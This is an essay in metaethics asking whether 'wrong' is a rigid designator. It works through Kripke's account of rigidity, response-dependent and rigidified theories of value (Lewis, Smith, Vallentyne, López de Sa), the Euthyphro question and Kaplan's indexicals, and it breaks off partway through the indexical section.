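# Are Moral Terms Rigid Designators? Whether a Change in Human Values Would Change What "Right" Means

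## What it means for a word to be a rigid designator

A rigid designator is an expression that refers to the same thing in every possible situation we use it to describe. Saul Kripke used the idea in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) to argue that proper names work differently from descriptions. Philosophers have since applied it in metaethics, which studies what moral statements mean and what, if anything, makes them true. People's values differ between societies, change over the centuries, and could easily have turned out differently. If "wrong" refers to whatever the people who use the word condemn, cruelty would stop being wrong if they stopped condemning it. Treating "wrong" as a rigid designator seems to answer this old worry, because a rigid word refers to the same thing whatever people come to feel about it.

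Treating moral terms as rigid designators is a less secure solution than it looks, because a word can be rigid and still name something that depends entirely on people's feelings. To see how, we need to look closely at Kripke's definition, which fits names of single objects most easily, and at how it changes when applied to an adjective like "wrong".

### Names and descriptions

Philosophers usually define rigid designators in terms of possible worlds. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, and the actual world is the way things are. Kripke calls something a rigid designator "if in every possible world it designates the same object". He adds that the object need not exist in every world. Richard Nixon might never have existed if his parents had not married, but "Nixon" is still a rigid designator. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rigid Designators*,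 the expression must pick out the same object wherever that object exists and never pick out anything else.

Nixon won the American presidential election of 1968, so "Nixon" and "the winner of the 1968 election" pick out the same man. When we describe a possible world in which Hubert Humphrey won instead, "the winner of the 1968 election" picks out Humphrey, but "Nixon" still picks out Nixon. The name is therefore rigid, and the description is not. Kripke tests for rigidity by asking whether someone other than X might have been X. Someone other than the President in 1970 might have been the President in 1970, since Humphrey might have been. But nobody other than Nixon might have been Nixon, although Nixon might have gone by another name.

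Whether a name is rigid can affect the truth of a whole sentence. Kripke's example is "Aristotle was fond of dogs". Bertrand Russell had treated names as disguised descriptions, so that "Aristotle" would be short for something like "the last great philosopher of antiquity". In the actual world, the sentence has the same truth value whether "Aristotle" refers rigidly to the man or abbreviates that description. But suppose someone else had been the last great philosopher of antiquity. On Russell's reading, whether the sentence is true of that situation depends on whether this other person liked dogs. Kripke thinks that is plainly wrong, because the sentence is about Aristotle.

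Kripke holds that we do not have to find out which person in another possible world is Nixon, even though Nixon might have a different career or different opinions there. Possible worlds are "stipulated, not discovered by powerful telescopes", so we take the man we already know and ask what might have happened to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some critics think this still leaves us needing an explanation of why the stipulation is about a person and not, say, the person's body, which was also present when the name was given. This gap rarely bothers anyone when the word names a person, but it is harder to ignore with "wrong", because philosophers disagree about which property we would be stipulating about.

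Logicians state the definition more compactly by assigning each expression a function that takes each possible world to the thing the expression picks out there. The function for "the winner of the 1968 election" yields Nixon for some worlds and Humphrey for others. The function for a rigid designator is constant, which means it yields the same thing for every world.

### Other worlds in our own words

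An old riddle asks how many legs a horse would have if people called its tail a leg. The answer is four, because the riddle is in our English, in which a tail is not a leg. The people in the riddle would say "horses have five legs", and this would be true in their language, because their word "leg" would also cover tails.

Kripke makes the same point to prevent a misreading. When he says that a name picks out the same thing in every world, he means the name as we use it, not as the inhabitants of those worlds use it. People might have used the words "two plus two equals four" to mean that seven is even, but nobody thinks this makes it contingent that two plus two equals four. Similarly, when we describe a world in which everyone, including us, speaks German, we describe it in English, "with our meanings and our references".

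A story about people who apply the word "wrong" differently is, so far, only a story about words. But some words, in our own sense of them, describe things that do depend on people's attitudes. If tastes had gone another way, powdered wigs would be fashionable today, in our sense of "fashionable", because being fashionable consists in people liking a thing and wearing it. A horse would still have four legs whatever people said or felt. Whether wrongness depends on what people say or feel is a further question, and we can't answer it just by noting that we describe other worlds in our own words.

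### Three questions about a drug

Suppose a drug that makes everyone who takes it approve of cruelty for fun gets into the whole world's drinking water. People who would once have stopped a boy from tormenting a cat now gather to watch without regret. The drug changes only what people approve of. The cat suffers as it did before, and everybody knows it. People still call theft and fraud "wrong", but they no longer use the word for cruelty.

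The question "Would changing our values in this way change morality?" can mean three different things, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

In the change-of-values test, we ask whether cruelty for fun would still be wrong in a world where everybody had taken the drug. We ask this now, in our own language, without having taken the drug ourselves. The drugged people would cheerfully say "there is nothing wrong with it", but that doesn't settle the matter, any more than the people in the riddle settle how many legs a horse has. The fact that we are using our own word doesn't settle it either, since the same is true of "fashionable". Most of us are inclined to answer that cruelty would be as wrong as ever, and philosophers use that inclination as evidence when they test their accounts of moral words, though a philosopher with strong enough grounds for an account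 may decide to explain the inclination away.

A separate question is whether the drugged people's word "wrong" would mean what ours means. If it would, they have a false belief about cruelty. If their word has come to stand for something else, their sentence "cruelty is not wrong" could be true without contradicting anything we say. This question is about their language, and either answer is consistent with holding that cruelty in their world is wrong.

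The remaining question is about actual changes in the values of the people who speak the language. If the drug reached our own water next year, would our word "wrong" still stand for what it stands for today? In the change-of-values test, we use our present language to describe people with different values, so the meanings of our words stay fixed. But if our own values changed, our language could change with them, and eventually there may be nobody left who speaks the old one. Rigidity doesn't prevent that. English speakers once used "nice" to mean foolish, and nothing about how the word worked then could have stopped their descendants from using it as we do.

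The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related notion, temporal rigidity, which an expression has if it picks out the same thing no matter which time we use it to talk about. "Hesperus", an old name for Venus, is temporally rigid. "The brightest object in the evening sky apart from the moon" is not, since a passing comet may outshine Venus for a week. Temporal rigidity concerns how we now use an expression to talk about other times, and doesn't settle whether people at those times use it in the same way.

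A person can consistently hold that cruelty would still be wrong in the drugged world, that the drugged people's word "wrong" would stand for something else, and that the meaning of our own word would change in the same way if we drank the water.

### Fixing a reference and giving a meaning

Kripke's best-known example of a rigid designator is "one metre". Suppose someone defines one metre as the length of a certain stick in Paris, stick S, at a particular time t₀. Kripke argues that S could still have failed to be one metre long at t₀, because the person giving the definition has a certain length in mind and uses the stick to pick it out only because it happens to have that length. If somebody had heated the stick beforehand, it would have been longer than one metre. "One metre" is a rigid designator because it picks out the same length in every possible world, whereas "the length of S at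 t₀" picks out different lengths in different worlds.

In Kripke's terms, the stick fixes the word's reference. A reference-fixer is a fact or description that settles what a word picks out without being part of the word's meaning. By contrast, a description that gives the word's meaning could replace the word anywhere. A reference-fixer can be an incidental fact about the thing. Kripke believes the yard began as the distance from the nose of King Henry I of England to the fingertip of his outstretched arm. If an accident had shortened the King's arm, that distance would have been less than a yard. Kripke also admits to a "gut feeling" that being evil is part of the meaning of "Hitler", but he rejects it because Hitler might have spent all his days quietly in Linz and would still have been Hitler.

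The example illustrates a general distinction between semantics, which covers what a word means or picks out, and metasemantics, which covers why it has that meaning. The two vary independently, as two invented words from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy show. Suppose we use a description to introduce "Joy" as a name for whoever is in fact the most joyful individual. The name is rigid: we can use it to talk about worlds in which that same individual is glum. Now suppose we point at an old painting and let "Originalowner" stand, for each possible world, for whoever first owned the painting in that world. This word is non-rigid, even though we introduced it by pointing at an object.

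Human attitudes could therefore enter an account of "wrong" in two ways. They could be part of the word's meaning, so that someone who calls an act wrong is saying something about how people feel. Or they could only fix the word's reference, as the metre stick does for "metre". "Wrong" would then stand for a particular property because of what human beings happen to care about, but calling an act wrong would not be a statement about human beings. On this account, the drug changes the attitudes people used to fix the reference, just as heat changes the length of the stick. Cruelty in the drugged world would still be wrong for the same reason that the heated stick would be longer than a metre.

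Someone who uses stick S to fix the reference of "metre" knows without measuring that S is one metre long at t₀, even though it might not have been. Philosophers call such truths contingent a priori, though they dispute whether Kripke's examples qualify. If people fixed the reference of "wrong" by way of what they condemn, they would know without much inquiry that what they condemn is wrong, but it would still be possible for people to condemn the wrong things. That would explain why our values seem to us such a good guide to morality and yet do not seem to create it. It would also make it hard to see how a whole community could have been badly mistaken when it fixed the reference. Nobody formally fixed the reference of "wrong", but the metre example shows that attitudes can help to determine what a word refers to without being what we are talking about when we use it.

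Heimir Geirsson (2014), in *Moral Twin Earth, Intuitions, and Kind Terms*, argues that if the reference of "water" tracked water's appearance and behaviour, the word would not be rigid, because it would refer to a different liquid in a world where that liquid looked and behaved the same way. Whether this follows depends on how the tracking works. If "water" refers, in each world we describe, to whatever looks and behaves that way there, then it is like "the winner of the 1968 election" and Geirsson is right. But appearance and behaviour in the actual world may instead settle permanently which liquid our word names. Then, although people surrounded by the other liquid would use the sound "water" for it, our word would still refer to our liquid when we described their world.

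### "Wrong" as a predicate

Nixon, Venus and the length of one metre are each a single thing, but "wrong" is a predicate that is true of many acts. The set of things a predicate is true of in a given world is its extension there, and the extension of "wrong" differs from world to world. If somebody stole a bicycle yesterday, that theft is in the set of wrong acts in the actual world but not in a world where the thief stayed at home. Nathan Salmon (2004), in *Are General Terms Rigid?*, makes the same observation about "tiger", since the tigers in one world may not be the tigers in another. Hardly any ordinary predicate has the same extension in every world, so it is more natural to call a predicate rigid if it expresses the same property in every world. "Tiger" expresses the property of being a tiger whichever animals have it, and "wrong", if it is rigid, expresses one property whichever acts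 have it.

A little notation helps. Let f(w) be the property that "wrong", as we use it, picks out when we describe world w. Let ext(P, w) be the set of things that have property P in w. The acts that "wrong" is true of in w are then

ext(f(w), w)

and the world w comes in twice. To call "wrong" rigid is to say that f is constant, so that the inner w makes no difference. The outer w is still there. Which things have a given property in a world depends on what that world is like, and if the property concerns people's attitudes, it depends on the attitudes people have there. In the change-of-values test, w is the drugged world and one asks whether cruelty for fun is in the set. Rigidity on its own does not tell us. (The drugged people's word "wrong" has a function of its own, and whether it matches ours is the question about their language.)

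A well-known objection is that if a predicate is rigid whenever it expresses the same property in every world, nearly every predicate is rigid. "Bachelor" and "livestock" both meet that condition. Scott Soames, whom Salmon quotes, concluded that "there is no point in defining a notion of rigidity for predicates" on which all of them turn out rigid. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Schwartz suspects that this view confuses the special feature of names with the fact that every meaningful expression keeps its meaning when we talk about other worlds. Corine Besson, in *Rigidity, Natural Kind Terms and Metasemantics*, reports that many philosophers think for this reason that the notion cannot be extended to general terms, such as "tiger" or "blue".

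The objection is especially serious for ethics. The predicate "disapproved of by the people there", where "there" refers to whatever world is under discussion, expresses the same property in every world, so it is rigid by the proposed standard. Yet cruelty for fun has that property in the actual world and lacks it in the drugged one. A philosopher who believed that "wrong" means exactly this could correctly call "wrong" a rigid designator by that standard, but would still have to admit that the drug makes cruelty for fun no longer wrong.

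Michael Devitt tried to avoid the triviality by changing the definition. He proposed that a general term is a rigid applier if whatever it applies to in one world, it also applies to in every other world where that thing exists. "Honeybee" is a rigid applier because a honeybee could not have been a dragonfly, but "livestock" is not, because a cow that is livestock might have lived wild. Salmon objects that a closely related definition, which Soames favoured as a reading of Kripke, makes colour words non-rigid, since a blue car might have been red, whereas Kripke apparently counted "blue" as rigid. Similarly, a joke that was wrong to make because the listener had just lost her father might have been harmless if he had lived. If it would have been the same joke, "wrong" fails Devitt's condition, even if nobody's attitudes have any bearing on right and wrong. So the definition does not measure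 what the change-of-values test is meant to measure. Eleonora Orlando (2009) has defended the older idea, that a rigid general term designates the same property in every world, against Devitt's criticisms.

Salmon also keeps the older idea but denies that it makes every general term rigid. His example is "My true love's eyes are the color of the sky". He argues that this "are" cannot be the "are" of identity, since the eyes are two things and the colour is one, so "the color of the sky" must function as "blue" does in "my true love's eyes are blue". But "the color of the sky" is a general term that is not rigid, because in each world it picks out whatever colour the sky has there, while "blue" picks out blue in every world. Joseph LaPorte has drawn a similar contrast between "white" and "the color of Antarctica". Moral-sounding phrases can follow the same pattern. "The kind of act the villagers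 condemn most" picks out theft in a world where the villagers hate thieves above all and blasphemy in a world where they are devout. This raises the question of whether "wrong" works like "blue" or like "the color of the sky".

That answers the charge that every general term is rigid. Haraldsen (2018), in *Rigidity and triviality*, separates this charge from a second demand, that a non-rigid reading should make some difference where one is available. In the moral case, the second demand is harder to meet. Devitt had asked why a phrase such as "the biological species typically farmed for honey" should count as a non-rigid designator of the honeybee, when it could equally be a rigid designator of a more artificial property, that of being the species typically farmed for honey. The villagers' phrase allows the same two readings. It may pick out theft in one world and blasphemy in another, or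 it may pick out the same property in every world, that of being of the kind the villagers condemn most. On either reading, it is true of the same acts in every world. In the notation above, one reading lets the inner w vary and the other relies on the outer w, but the resulting sets are identical. The choice of reading therefore does not affect which acts fall under the phrase after the villagers change their minds.

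Rigidity does matter for identity claims, though. Kripke showed that if two rigid designators pick out the same thing, it is necessarily true that they are identical in what they designate. As Geirsson stresses, this is why philosophers who want to identify goodness with a natural property, as water is identified with H₂O, need rigidity. But the result applies equally to identifying wrongness with local disapproval, which people who call "wrong" rigid usually hope to avoid. Suppose that "wrongness" and "being disapproved of by the people there" are both rigid and name the same property. Then they name the same property in every world, so in every world an act is wrong just when the people there disapprove of it. Instead of protecting morality from the drug, rigidity would then guarantee that wrongness varies with local disapproval.

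We therefore have to settle two questions about any account of "wrong" before we can say how it fares on the change-of-values test. First, does the word pick out the same property in every world we use it to describe? Second, does an act's having that property depend on anyone's attitudes, and if so, whose? It matters whose because the drug changes the attitudes of people in the drugged world, and so changes whether they disapprove of an act, but leaves attitudes in the actual world unchanged. If the property depended only on attitudes in the actual world, the drug would not change which acts have it.

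## Tying right and wrong to human responses

The simplest way to tie wrongness to people's attitudes is to say that an act is wrong in a world if and only if the people in that world disapprove of it. This view, called simple subjectivism, explains what wrongness is without assuming that the world contains anything besides people, their actions and their feelings about them. It also explains why people are usually reluctant to do what they think is wrong, since the wrongness and the reluctance come from the same feelings. But simple subjectivism fails the change-of-values test, so philosophers who wanted to keep these advantages have had to revise it.

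### How the simple view fails

In the world where a drug has made everybody approve of cruelty for fun, nobody disapproves of it. The simple view therefore implies that such cruelty is not wrong there, and that the boy who torments the cat does nothing wrong. Most of us judge that he acts wrongly, so the simple view is true only if that judgement is mistaken.

The view also gives odd results in the other direction. If everyone came to disapprove of writing with the left hand, left-handed people would do wrong whenever they signed their names. And a government that wanted cruelty to stop being wrong could put the drug in the water instead of preventing cruelty.

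Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, treats the simple view as one of several response-dependent accounts. Such an account identifies a property with a disposition to produce a certain response in certain beings under certain conditions. For wrongness, the response is disapproval, and the accounts differ over whose disapproval counts and under what conditions. Vallentyne argues that if only the disapproval of the people around the agent counts, then torture for fun is permissible in any world where those people approve of it, perhaps because of something in the atmosphere. He thinks we should say instead that these people are depraved and that their approval is irrelevant.

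He does allow that something like the simple view may be right about one kind of moral judgement, in which we assess people from their own point of view. We may well blame the boy less because everyone he knows would cheer him on. But this judgement about the boy doesn't settle whether what he does to the cat is wrong.

### What we would value under ideal conditions

Someone who wants to keep wrongness tied to attitudes can start by being more selective about which attitudes count. People disapprove of things out of ignorance or anger, or because their neighbours do, and these attitudes are a poor guide even to what those people care about. *Dispositional Theories of Value*, a symposium with papers by Smith, Lewis and Johnston (1989), discusses accounts based instead on how people would respond in suitable conditions.

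*Dispositional theories of value* (Lewis 1999, reprint) starts from a schema that equates values with what we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to say what valuing is, what sorts of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence is necessary or contingent.

López de Sa (2006), in *The Case against Evaluative Realism*, sets out several of Lewis's answers. Valuing something is desiring to desire it. A smoker who loves cigarettes but wishes he didn't want them desires to smoke without valuing it. Conditions are ideal when we imagine the thing as fully as we can. "We" are the people who are disposed to value the thing exactly as the speaker is. This group need not include all of humanity. If half of humanity would value something after imagining it as fully as possible and the other half would not, the two halves would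 mean different groups by "we".

How well Lewis's theory handles the drug case depends on how much the drug changes what people are disposed to value. The drugged people might enjoy cruelty but wish they didn't, as a smoker might with cigarettes, or they might recoil if they vividly imagined being the cat. In either case they are still disposed to value what we value, and cruelty is as bad in their world as in ours. But suppose they can vividly imagine the cat's pain, enjoy it and are glad that they do. If "we" in Lewis's theory refers to people as they are in whatever world we are describing, cruelty for fun is no longer bad in their world.

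Michael Smith's paper begins with a puzzle about motivation. Moral judgements seem to be beliefs, and they also seem to be necessarily connected with motivation to act. But Smith accepts David Hume's view that motivation requires desire, and no ordinary belief guarantees that its holder has any particular desire. Smith answers that a belief about what is right is a belief about what one would desire if one reasoned well. An act is right for an agent if and only if she would desire to do it if she deliberated in accordance with certain valid principles of reason. His example is the principle that if you can relieve someone's pain by doing something, then doing it is, other things being equal, desirable. A person who believes she could relieve someone's pain but has no desire to do so is to that extent irrational.

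Smith does not regard his analysis of rightness as a rival to Lewis's theory, which analyses value in general. But Lewis considers the responses of people who share the speaker's dispositions, whereas Smith thinks that good reasons for a moral belief would convince any rational creature. People who disagree about whether Turner or Pollock is the better painter can attribute the disagreement to taste and stop arguing, but when they disagree about how much justice matters compared with self-interest, they assume that at least one of them is mistaken and look for reasons that the other would have to accept.

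Mark Johnston introduced the term "response-dependent" for concepts bound up with our concepts of our own responses. López de Sa notes that Johnston and Smith both resisted Lewis's description of ideal conditions. Some philosophers would require the valuer to know all the relevant non-evaluative facts as well as to imagine the thing vividly. A person might imagine the cat's pain perfectly without knowing that the cat will die of its injuries. López de Sa is inclined to side with Lewis, who thought that such knowledge matters when we weigh values against each other but not when we work out what the values are.

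Knowing more would not change how the drugged people respond, because they already know what happens to the cat. Unless Smith is right that every rational creature would agree, a deep enough change in people's dispositions still changes what is wrong in their world.

### Rigidifying the analysis

A quicker repair is to rewrite the simple view so that an act is wrong in any world if and only if we, as we actually are, would disapprove of it. Philosophers call this rigidifying the analysis. The boy in the drugged world now does wrong because we disapprove of his tormenting the cat, whatever the attitudes of the people there.

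Rigidifying holds constant only the attitudes by which we judge, so other facts about the drugged world still matter. If cats there felt no pain and liked having their tails pulled, we would not object to pulling them, and it would not be wrong.

The key word here is "actually", which logicians treat as an operator that takes us back from whatever world we are describing to the actual one. Someone who says that taxes could have been higher than they are is comparing taxes in another possible world with taxes in ours, not saying that taxes could have been higher than themselves. She can make this plain by saying "higher than they actually are". J. N. Crossley and Lloyd Humberstone studied the operator's logic in 1977, and Davies and Humberstone (1980) used it in *Two notions of necessity* to distinguish two things a philosopher might mean by calling a truth necessary. Smith cites the 1980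 paper as one source of the idea of applying the operator to attitudes.

Suppose it is raining. Then "it is actually raining" is true of every possible world, including the dry ones, because "actually" always refers to our own world. The sentence is therefore necessary in the ordinary sense, in which we hold the actual world fixed and vary the world we describe. This seems a weak sort of necessity, since the weather could easily have been different. In Davies and Humberstone's other sense, a sentence is necessary only if it is true whichever world we take to be actual. "It is actually raining" is not necessary in this sense, because some of the worlds we could take to be actual are dry.

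### Two worlds, each taken as actual

We need only two worlds to see what rigidifying does to morality, one where people disapprove of cruelty for fun and one where they approve of it. We can take either world as actual, which means supposing that we are the people in it and that their attitudes are our actual ones. We can then describe either that world or the other one. The table lists the verdict on cruelty for fun in each case.

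| | Describing the disapproving world | Describing the approving world |
|---|---|---|
| **Taking the disapproving world as actual** | Simple view: wrong. Rigidified view: wrong. | Simple view: not wrong. Rigidified view: wrong. |
| **Taking the approving world as actual** | Simple view: wrong. Rigidified view: not wrong. | Simple view: not wrong. Rigidified view: not wrong. |

The change-of-values test is in the top right-hand cell, where people who disapprove of cruelty describe a world in which everyone approves of it. Rigidifying changes the verdict there, as intended. It also changes the verdict in the bottom left-hand cell, where people who approve of cruelty describe a world in which nobody does. They can now say that cruelty would not have been wrong even if nobody had approved of it. On the rigidified view, the verdict is the same across each row because the attitudes of the people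 in the world described no longer count.

The two views agree along the diagonal from top left to bottom right. Let v be the world taken as actual and w the world described. On the simple view, an act is wrong if and only if the people in w disapprove of it. On the rigidified view, an act is wrong if and only if the people in v would disapprove of it as it is in w. On the diagonal, v and w are the same world, so both views rely on the same people's disapproval. On the rigidified view, "cruelty for fun is wrong" is necessary for us in the ordinary sense, but not in Davies and Humberstone's other sense, since it is false when we take the world whose people approve of such cruelty as actual.

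Rigidifying also has a drawback. Tying value to attitudes was appealing partly because it guaranteed that anything valuable would move us, at least when we were thinking clearly and not weak-willed. If we rigidify, this guarantee holds only for people with our actual dispositions. Cruelty in the approving world would count as wrong, yet the people there would feel no reluctance about it even under ideal conditions. López de Sa thinks this drawback is serious enough that we should leave the analysis unrigidified.

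López de Sa thinks few of us would insist that *The Simpsons* would still be funny if our sense of humour changed so completely that nobody was disposed to find it amusing. He believes goodness works in the same way, and gives the example of a lie that a friend tells him and that he is disposed to value. If he had been stricter about honesty, he says, the lie would not have been good. He admits that people often claim not to share this intuition. The example is also much milder than the drug example. The person who values the lie is the one who hears it, and it is easier to believe that its goodness depends on what he cares about than that the wrongness of tormenting a cat depends on what the onlookers enjoy.

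### Whether the worry has gone away

Lewis calls his theory subjective because it analyses value in terms of our attitudes, but he denies it implies that different things would have been values if our dispositions had been different. "Not quite", he adds, "but it comes too close for comfort." Commentators disagree about whether his theory is rigidified. Vallentyne classes it as rigid, while López de Sa uses it as the model for his own unrigidified account. A rigidified reading may explain why Lewis denies the implication but is still uncomfortable.

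Rigidifying makes it false to say "if we had approved of cruelty, it would not have been wrong". But it gives no reason to be less troubled by the thought that morality depends on what we happen to feel. In a world where people approve of cruelty, they use "wrong" by the same rule as we do, applying it to what members of their own community actually disapprove of. They therefore speak truly when they say "cruelty is not wrong", and the rule gives our attitudes no priority over theirs.

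A defender of rigidifying can reply that this is only a point about language. If the stick in Paris had been longer, people following the same rule would have used "metre" for a greater length, but nobody concludes that the height of a door depends on a stick. Similarly, the approving people's word "wrong" stands for a different property from ours, so they are not contradicting us. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the approving people have refuted us. But nobody minds that the choice of stick was arbitrary, whereas Smith argues that we do mind, and should, if our moral concerns are arbitrary in the same way.

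Smith develops Philippa Foot's example of the citizens who defended Leningrad during the siege. They loved Leningrad because they had grown up there, and they would have loved Berlin if they had grown up in Berlin. They could know this without loving their city any less, but they could not sensibly have disapproved of Berliners for loving Berlin. If our concern for justice were like that, he argues, we could not sensibly disapprove of people who care only for themselves. We could dislike them, as he dislikes people who grin all the time. But he would consider getting rid of that dislike if he had a method and a motive, and he thinks we could not treat our disapproval of injustice so lightly.

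Smith thinks rigidifying does not help with this. It allows me to say that I dislike both selfish people and myself in any world where I don't care about justice. But in one of those other worlds, I dislike my actual self for caring about anybody else. The two rows of the table show these attitudes, and each looks peculiar beside the other. Smith concludes that disapproval makes sense only if we think we have a justification for caring about justice that the selfish person fails to appreciate.

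Lewis was more willing to accept some contingency. Smith quotes him as saying that "it won't help to juggle terms" by calling the connection between values and our dispositions a rational necessity. If someone could fully imagine the cat's pain and still be glad to cause it, calling him irrational would not by itself give him a reason to stop. Nolan (2021) reports in *What Would Lewis Do?* that Lewis described his position as "subjectivism with bells and whistles". A subjectivist of this sort can still oppose cruelty in every world while knowing that people with other dispositions would oppose something else. But if Smith is right, he can't regard those people as mistaken.

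### If it turned out that we approve

We can ask what would have been the case if things had gone differently, or what is the case if something surprising proves true, and the answers may differ. If someone had heated the stick in Paris before t₀, it would have been longer than a metre. But if we discover that the stick was hot at t₀, a metre is longer than we thought.

The rigidified view has the same two implications for cruelty. If we had approved of cruelty, it would still have been wrong. But if it turns out that we do approve of it, it is not wrong and never was. The second implication, in the bottom right-hand cell of the table, seems as bad as the result that rigidifying was supposed to avoid. In one way it is worse, because on the simple view cruelty would remain wrong in worlds where people hate it, while on the rigidified view our approval would make it permissible in every world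 where the victims suffer as they do here.

If our current attitudes are what count, we can fairly dismiss the supposition as idle, because we already know we disapprove of cruelty. That reply is less convincing for a dispositional theory, because we know much less about what we would desire to desire after imagining everything as fully as possible. People who become familiar with suffering sometimes become indifferent to it.

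Lewis, whom Svavarsdóttir quotes in *Emotional Reactions and Ascriptions of Value* (2020), holds that values could not differ from what we are disposed to value. He says his theory therefore explains why we ignore that supposed possibility when we investigate what is valuable. He challenges anyone who disagrees to tell a detailed story in which some specific thing is valuable although we are not disposed to value it, or in which we are disposed to value something that has no value. Svavarsdóttir thinks this can be done. A person might be very concerned to keep her surroundings spotless and yet doubt that spotlessness is of great value, and a theological story might supply more of the detail Lewis asks for. She concludes that he has not shown that his theory captures our ordinary concept of value, although one could still recommend it as a reform of that concept.

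Cruelty seems to be another counterexample. If psychologists established that we would all approve of cruelty for fun under Lewis's ideal conditions, few of us would conclude that it had never been wrong. We would more likely suspect that the conditions were not ideal after all, or that something was the matter with us.

An account can accommodate that second suspicion only if it changes the diagonal of the table, and Smith's appeal to convergence would do so. Suppose that valid principles of reason require every rational creature to want to relieve pain. Then people who approve of cruelty for fun are reasoning badly, whether they live in another world or turn out to be us, and all four cells of the table read "wrong". An ideal observer theory, on which an act is wrong if fully rational and perfectly benevolent beings would disapprove of it, has the same effect, but requiring the observers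 to be benevolent already rules out their approving of cruelty. Smith avoids this difficulty if he can derive concern for other people's pain from reason alone. Vallentyne also reports Geoffrey Sayre-McCord's doubt that the responses of ideal observers, who are so unlike us, matter to our practical concerns.

Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can. Smith claims only that we think of moral requirements as requirements of reason, and he admits that there may not be any such requirements. Foot thought the idea an illusion. Simon Blackburn calls the argument that would prove nasty people unreasonable "the holy grail of moral philosophy". Smith replies that even arithmetic eventually rests on dispositions that we simply take for granted, such as answering "12" when asked for the sum of 7 and 5, and that we don't think arithmetic arbitrary on that account. The comparison is not entirely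 reassuring, because someone who adds in a deviant way will soon find that he has too little money or too few floorboards, while the drugged people need never run into any trouble that they would recognise.

If there are no principles of the kind Smith describes, on his analysis every judgement that an act is right is strictly speaking false. He points out that we could respond by revising our concept of rightness, for example by adopting a relativistic dispositional theory. What is right would then depend again on what we turn out to approve of.

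### The Euthyphro question

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love pious acts because they are pious, or whether the acts are pious because the gods love them. We can likewise ask whether we disapprove of cruelty because it is wrong, or whether it is wrong because we disapprove of it. A simple subjectivist has to say that our disapproval makes it wrong. This seems backwards, since we would normally explain why cruelty to a cat is wrong by pointing to the cat's pain. Rigidifying does not obviously help. On the rigidified view, cruelty is wrong in the drugged world as well as in ours, but the explanation in both cases still seems to be that we disapprove of it.

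Vallentyne replies that a rigidified account is a form of objectivism. Suppose the feature of acts that actually arouses our disapproval is their failure to maximise happiness. Then, on the rigidified account, an act in any world is wrong if and only if it fails to maximise happiness. Our attitudes help us to pick out this feature, as the stick helps us to pick out a length, but the feature does not depend on our attitudes. The drugged boy's act would have it even if no one had ever disapproved of anything. If Vallentyne is right, we can say that the act is wrong because of what happens to the cat, and that our disapproval explains only why we use the word "wrong" for such acts.

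His argument relies on his stated assumption that if two properties necessarily belong to the same things, they are one property. By that standard, failing to maximise happiness and being something we actually disapprove of are the same property. But we can use "because" to distinguish between things that necessarily go together. Necessarily, the proposition that the cat is in pain is true if and only if the cat is in pain. Yet the proposition is true because the cat is in pain, and it would be absurd to say that the cat is in pain because the proposition is true. So showing that two properties necessarily belong to the same acts is not enough to answer Socrates.

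López de Sa describes a dispute about colour that shows how much this leaves open. Some philosophers think redness is a fully objective feature of things, and others think it is a disposition to look a certain way to normal human beings as they actually are. Both can agree that, necessarily, a thing is red if and only if it is disposed to look red to normal human beings in normal conditions, as both actually are. They disagree about whether this is so because of what redness is. Philosophers who accept the rigidified account of wrongness can disagree in the same way. If they identify wrongness with the feature that arouses our disapproval, they avoid the complaint that our attitudes make cruelty wrong, but they give up the subjectivist's idea that wrongness comes from our attitudes. If they identify it with the disposition to arouse our disapproval, they keep that idea but have to answer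 the complaint.

Vallentyne himself gives a reason not to conclude much from an equivalence between a property and a response. We can write such an equivalence for any property if we can choose which beings respond. For example, a thing is square if and only if a perfect detector of squareness would perceive it as square, but squareness plainly does not depend on detectors.

Johnston has raised a related difficulty about explanation. López de Sa reports the argument and takes it to show that we cannot explain why people are generally disposed to respond to things in a certain way by citing a property whose possession, in each world, depends on those same responses. On an unrigidified account, therefore, the wrongness of cruelty cannot explain why people are disposed to disapprove of it. López de Sa accepts this. Perhaps certain jokes amuse us because they make us expect a connection between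 unconnected ideas, and we would not cite their being funny as a further cause. He thinks the same is true of values generally. This account will not satisfy someone who believes that people turned against slavery partly because it was wrong.

Lillehammer (1999), in *Analytical Dispositionalism and Practical Reason*, describes a position between these, which he calls metaphysical modesty. On this view, people's reasons for action depend on how they would respond in favourable circumstances, not on how they actually respond. The approval of the drugged people need not count, then, if the drug has made their circumstances unfavourable. But Socrates could ask his question again about the circumstances. Are they favourable because people in them recognise what is wrong, or are acts wrong because people in those circumstances would object to them? Smith can say that rational creatures would agree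 because the principles they reason by are valid. That seems to make the principles valid independently of anybody's desires, which lets us say what most of us wanted to say about the cat. Our responses, when we reason well, would then show us what is wrong without making it wrong.

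## Moral words as indexicals

If our actual attitudes settle what "wrong" stands for, then what it stands for depends on who "we" are. Neighbours who speak the same language can have opposed values, so there may be no single attitude to cruelty that we all share. Some philosophers conclude that each speaker's own values settle what "wrong" stands for when that speaker uses it. On their view, "wrong" is an indexical, a word such as "I", "here" or "yesterday" whose reference depends on who uses it, where or when.

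An indexical can be rigid even though it refers to different things on different occasions. "I" is both indexical and rigid, and an indexical account of "wrong" can pass the change-of-values test for the same reason. The account has more trouble explaining moral disagreement.

### Character and content

David Kaplan's *Demonstratives* (1989) distinguishes two aspects of a word's meaning that people often confuse, its character and its content. A word's character is the rule for using it, which competent speakers know and which stays the same across occasions. Its content is what it contributes to what somebody says on a particular occasion. The character of "I" is roughly the rule that "I" refers to whoever is speaking. When Rosa says "I am hungry", the content of "I" is Rosa, and when Karl says it, the content is Karl. They follow the same rule but say different things, so one may be right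 while the other is wrong.

In Kaplan's framework, a character is a function from contexts to contents. A context includes a speaker, a time, a place and the world in which the speaker is talking. If the speaker is describing some other world, that world is not part of the context.

This is why "I" is rigid on each occasion. Suppose Rosa says "If Karl were speaking now, I would be listening". In the world she describes, Karl is the speaker, but her "I" still picks out Rosa, because we apply the rule only to the context in which she is talking, not to the world she describes. If "I" were short for "the person speaking", her sentence could mean that in that world the person speaking would be listening, which is not what she means.

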